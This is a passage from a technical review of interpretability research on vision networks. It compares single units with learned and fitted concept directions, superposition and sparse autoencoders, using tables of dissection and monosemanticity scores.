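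Doumanoglou and colleagues require concept directions to be at right angles because many concepts are independent. If the directions for "car" and "red" met at less than 90 degrees, a red object would increase the car detector's output. The requirement suits related concepts less well. A car door is part of a car, so its activations should lie partly along the car direction, and the researchers acknowledge that their method does not handle such cases.

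Labels enter only after the search, when network dissection assigns each direction a concept.

### Results and the threshold problem

The full method raised S1, the sum of the directions' IoU values, in all four networks (AlexNet and ResNet18 trained on Places365, and GoogLeNet and VGG16 trained on ImageNet). S2, which counts each concept only once, rose notably in ResNet18 but stayed about the same in VGG16. The VGG16 rotation therefore produced more detectors or better ones, but they did not cover many more concepts.

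The gains depended on the penalty for inactive directions. Without it, S1 fell well below the unit basis's score in both ResNet18 and VGG16, so sparse activations alone do not guarantee an interpretable basis.

The comparison also favours the learned directions because only the units follow the 0.5% rule. For a concept that fills 10% of the pixels, that rule limits the IoU to about 0.05, whereas a learned threshold that marks 5% of the pixels could reach 0.5. A direction that detects sky could therefore score higher than a sky unit because of its threshold alone. Using fitted thresholds for both, or the 0.5% rule for both, would isolate the effect of the rotation. Learned thresholds alone were not enough, though, because the runs without the third penalty also had them.

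The later study *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence in Deep Vision Networks* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) gives exact scores for five networks. Its directions need not be perpendicular, so they no longer form a rotation. The search also uses the network's predictions. It moves activations to a point where every concept detector's output is uncertain, and favours directions for which the network's class prediction is then uncertain too.

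The study reports average precision. This metric ranks image patches by how strongly they activate a direction, then summarises precision (the share of selected patches that contain the concept) across all thresholds. It avoids most of the threshold problem, but the choice of label still depends on a mask. The table compares the units with an equal number of directions learned by the variant of the method that lets activations move in any direction. It also includes principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to rotate data.

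| Network | S1: units / PCA / learned | S2: units / PCA / learned | Average precision: units / PCA / learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 34.6 / 19.4 / 52.5 | 18.7 / 5.6 / 37.8 | 0.43 / 0.16 / 0.51 |
| VGG16 | 30.6 / 30.3 / 41.2 | 10.3 / 3.5 / 11.1 | 0.29 / 0.16 / 0.31 |
| Inception-v3 | 84.6 / 69.9 / 170.8 | 14.3 / 4.2 / 32.1 | 0.31 / 0.17 / 0.54 |
| ResNet50 | 90.4 / 74.3 / 209.2 | 16.6 / 3.6 / 33.0 | 0.26 / 0.10 / 0.43 |
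| EfficientNet | 35.9 / 48.0 / 40.4 | 7.1 / 3.1 / 19.1 | 0.29 / 0.18 / 0.36 |

The learned directions have higher average precision than the units in every network, so thresholds do not explain their whole advantage. In ResNet18, a learned direction fires at about 0.25% of patches on average and a unit at about 0.35%, so larger masks do not explain the advantage either.

In ResNet18, the gain in S2 comes from having fewer duplicates among the learned directions. Of the 512 units, 414 pass the usual cut-off of 0.04 and cover 204 concepts. Slightly fewer learned directions pass (407), but they cover 264 concepts.

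VGG16 is again the exception, with a gain of 35% in S1 but only 8% in S2. Its learned directions still look clearly better than its units on a measure that needs no labels, the average distance between the patches a direction responds to most confidently. Measured with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, this distance is 7.50 for units and 6.95 for learned directions. Some of the learned directions may pick out consistent patterns that Broden does not label.

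PCA shows how much the criterion for choosing a rotation matters. Its first axis is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later axis is the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to the earlier ones. In ResNet18, the PCA axes match only 63 concepts, 69% fewer than the units. That is not far from the 80% drop after a random rotation of AlexNet, but the PCA and unit counts are not strictly comparable because the PCA masks are larger. In EfficientNet, PCA has the highest S1 and the lowest S2, which means many of its axes match the same few concepts.

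### Fitting directions to labels

A search without labels can miss a direction that exists. To test whether a layer contains a direction for lamps, one can fit a direction to images in which people have marked lamps. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) did this for the concepts in Broden, mainly in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, and compared each fitted combination of units with the best single unit.

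One task was to predict whether an image contained the concept, using a weighted sum of each unit's average activation. At conv5, the combination did at least as well as the best unit for 88% of concepts. Another task was to mark the concept's pixels, and there the figure was 76%. (The combinations in the pixel task are not directions in the usual sense, because each unit's activations pass through a threshold before the weighted sum.)

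A single unit is a special case of a combination, so a perfectly fitted combination could never score worse than a single unit on the data used for fitting. The comparison used separate validation images, and most of the failures involved concepts with few examples or very small objects, which make the weights hard to learn. The percentages therefore probably understate how often a better combination exists.

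Fong and Vedaldi also refitted the weights using only the units with the largest weights. In the pixel task, performance peaked with 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. When predicting whether a concept was present, performance for most categories levelled off by 50 units. A direction that mainly uses 16 of 256 units is a mixture, but it is far more concentrated than those a random rotation produces. This fits the 2017 result, because if concepts lie close to small groups of unit axes, single units will match them imperfectly but much better than random mixtures will.

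Individual units also help detect several concepts. Conv5 unit 66, for instance, responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. Combinations of units improved on the best single unit by a factor of five or six in networks trained without human labels, compared with two to four in networks trained with labels. Fong and Vedaldi infer that the networks trained without labels spread Broden's concepts over more units.

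In *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation* (2018), Zhou, Sun and colleagues used fitted directions to explain a network's predictions. For each of 660 objects and parts, they trained a classifier to predict from the activations at one location whether the concept is there. The classifiers worked better on deeper networks, with a mean average precision of 0.63 for AlexNet and 0.80 for ResNet50.

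The final layer of such a network has a weight vector for each scene class. The researchers approximate this vector as a sum of concept directions with positive coefficients, adding one concept at a time, and leave the rest as a residual. For one image classified as a living room, "wall" contributed 24.8% of the score, "sofa" 9.3%, "table" 6.3% and the residual 40.2%. In all four networks tested, paid raters found these explanations more reasonable on average than ones built from labelled units.

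The average residual for ResNet50 was 65.9%, so the named concepts left most of the score unexplained. This is partly because the final convolutional layer has 2,048 units, and 660 directions cannot span a space of that size.

### More concepts than axes

The final convolutional layers of ResNet18 and VGG16 have 512 units each, so any rotation of them has 512 axes, too few to include all 660 fitted directions. Network dissection assigns at most one concept to each axis, so no rotation of AlexNet's conv5, which has 256 units, could match more than 256 of Broden's 1,197 concepts. Fong and Vedaldi use a similar count to argue that networks must represent concepts by combinations of units, but the limit applies to every rotation as well as to the unit basis.

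The space can hold more than 512 directions if they are not all at right angles to each other. When Doumanoglou and colleagues refitted the 660 directions, the mean angle between pairs was 85.7 degrees in ResNet18 and 88.2 in VGG16, with the closest pairs at 46 and 58 degrees. They see this as support for requiring right angles. But random directions in 512 dimensions also meet at about 90 degrees, with a standard deviation of 2.5 degrees. The fitted directions had standard deviations of 3.8 and 2.8 degrees, so most of the near-perpendicularity would be expected by chance.

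The smallest departure from right angles is easy to calculate. For n directions of length 1 in d dimensions, where n is larger than d,

average of cos² over all pairs ≥ (n − d) / (d(n − 1)).

With n = 660 and d = 512, the average is at least 0.00044, or a typical deviation of only 1.2 degrees. The concepts then interfere, because measuring one also picks up a little of the others. Suppose random directions represent the concepts, and each concept that is present has strength 1. If four other concepts are present at a location, they typically add noise of √4/√512 = 0.09 to a measurement. With 200 others, the noise is 0.63, and the concept becomes hard to detect.

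A layer can therefore represent more concepts than it has units, as long as few of those concepts are present at once. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes this arrangement, called superposition, as a leading explanation for units that respond to seemingly unrelated concepts.

### Sparse autoencoders in vision models

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for such surplus directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from a hidden layer in which only a few values are active at a time. These hidden values, called latents, can outnumber the original layer's units many times over. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied the technique to the early layers of a convolutional network and judged it promising there, as it had been in language models.

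*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares autoencoder latents with the original coordinates of CLIP's image encoder, a vision transformer. The monosemanticity score of a latent or coordinate is the average similarity between pairs of images, with more weight on pairs in which both images activate it strongly. A separate network measures the similarity. The table gives results for CLIP's last layer and an autoencoder with as many latents as the layer has coordinates.

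| Network that judges similarity | Average coordinate | Average latent | Best coordinate | Best latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| A smaller CLIP model | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

With DINOv2 as the judge, about 90% of the latents scored higher than the original coordinates. The autoencoder had no extra latents, so the advantage must come from choosing sparse directions. The size of the advantage depends on the judge. The average latent scored 12 times as high as the average coordinate under one judge, but only 1.2 times as high under the other, which assigns high similarity even to unrelated images.

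The score may also be unfair to coordinates that are active for every image. It rescales each set of activations to run from 0 to 1. If a coordinate's values follow a bell curve, an ordinary image gets a weight of about 0.5. Thousands of ordinary images outweigh the few that activate the coordinate most strongly, and the score approaches the average similarity of all images. That would explain why the coordinates in all five layers tested averaged the same 0.0135, with almost no variation. Setting all but the strongest activations to zero would make the comparison fairer.

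In a test with 71 participants and 1,000 pairs of image sets, the majority judged the higher-scoring set to be more focused 79% of the time. But each set contained only the 16 images with the highest activations, so the test has the same weakness as other comparisons based on top images.

More importantly for convolutional layers, these coordinates come from the residual stream or a linear projection after it, so no ReLU acts on them. The comparison is therefore more like comparing learned directions with random ones than with conv5 units. The results of Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas on convolutional networks are a better guide to how learned directions compare with conv5 units, and they show a smaller advantage.

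Unlike a rotation, a sparse autoencoder also loses information. With about 20 active latents per image, the autoencoder in the table reproduced 67% of the variance in CLIP's activations. Allowing only one active latent raised the average score to 0.37 but reduced the reproduced variance to 31%.

### When to study single units

Evidence from later ReLU layers suggests that readable units are less rare than researchers in 2026 often assume. *ESSI* (2026), for example, calls them the exception, citing the early layers of Inception, where some units resemble simple edge filters. In ResNet18, the units match 77% as many concepts as the learned directions do, whereas a random rotation left AlexNet with only 20% of the concepts its units had matched. On S2, which also reflects how closely each concept matches, ResNet18's units score half as high as the learned directions.

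Units are therefore a sensible starting point in a layer with a ReLU. They need no extra training and lose no information, and the ReLU acts on each one separately, which matters for studying how the layer computes its output. Learned directions need training data and a choice of settings, and a poor choice can produce a basis that scores below the units. There is much less reason to start with the coordinates of a residual stream, because they do little better than random directions. Scoring a layer's units against a few dozen random rotations would show which case applies.

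Single units are poor evidence of what a network lacks. A layer without a lamp unit may still have a good lamp direction spread over 16 units, which only fitting a direction to labelled images would reveal. Switching off the best lamp unit may not remove the network's information about lamps, and it may disturb other concepts that the unit helps represent.

A direction that is easier to interpret may have less influence on the network's output. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas pushed activations along each direction and measured how consistently the class predictions changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. In ResNet18, the average was 0.74 for PCA axes, 0.69 for units and 0.61 for the learned directions, the reverse of their interpretability ranking. In VGG16, the learned directions had the most influence, scoring 0.91 against 0.87 for units. Someone who wants to change a network's behaviour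 therefore needs to measure influence separately from interpretability.
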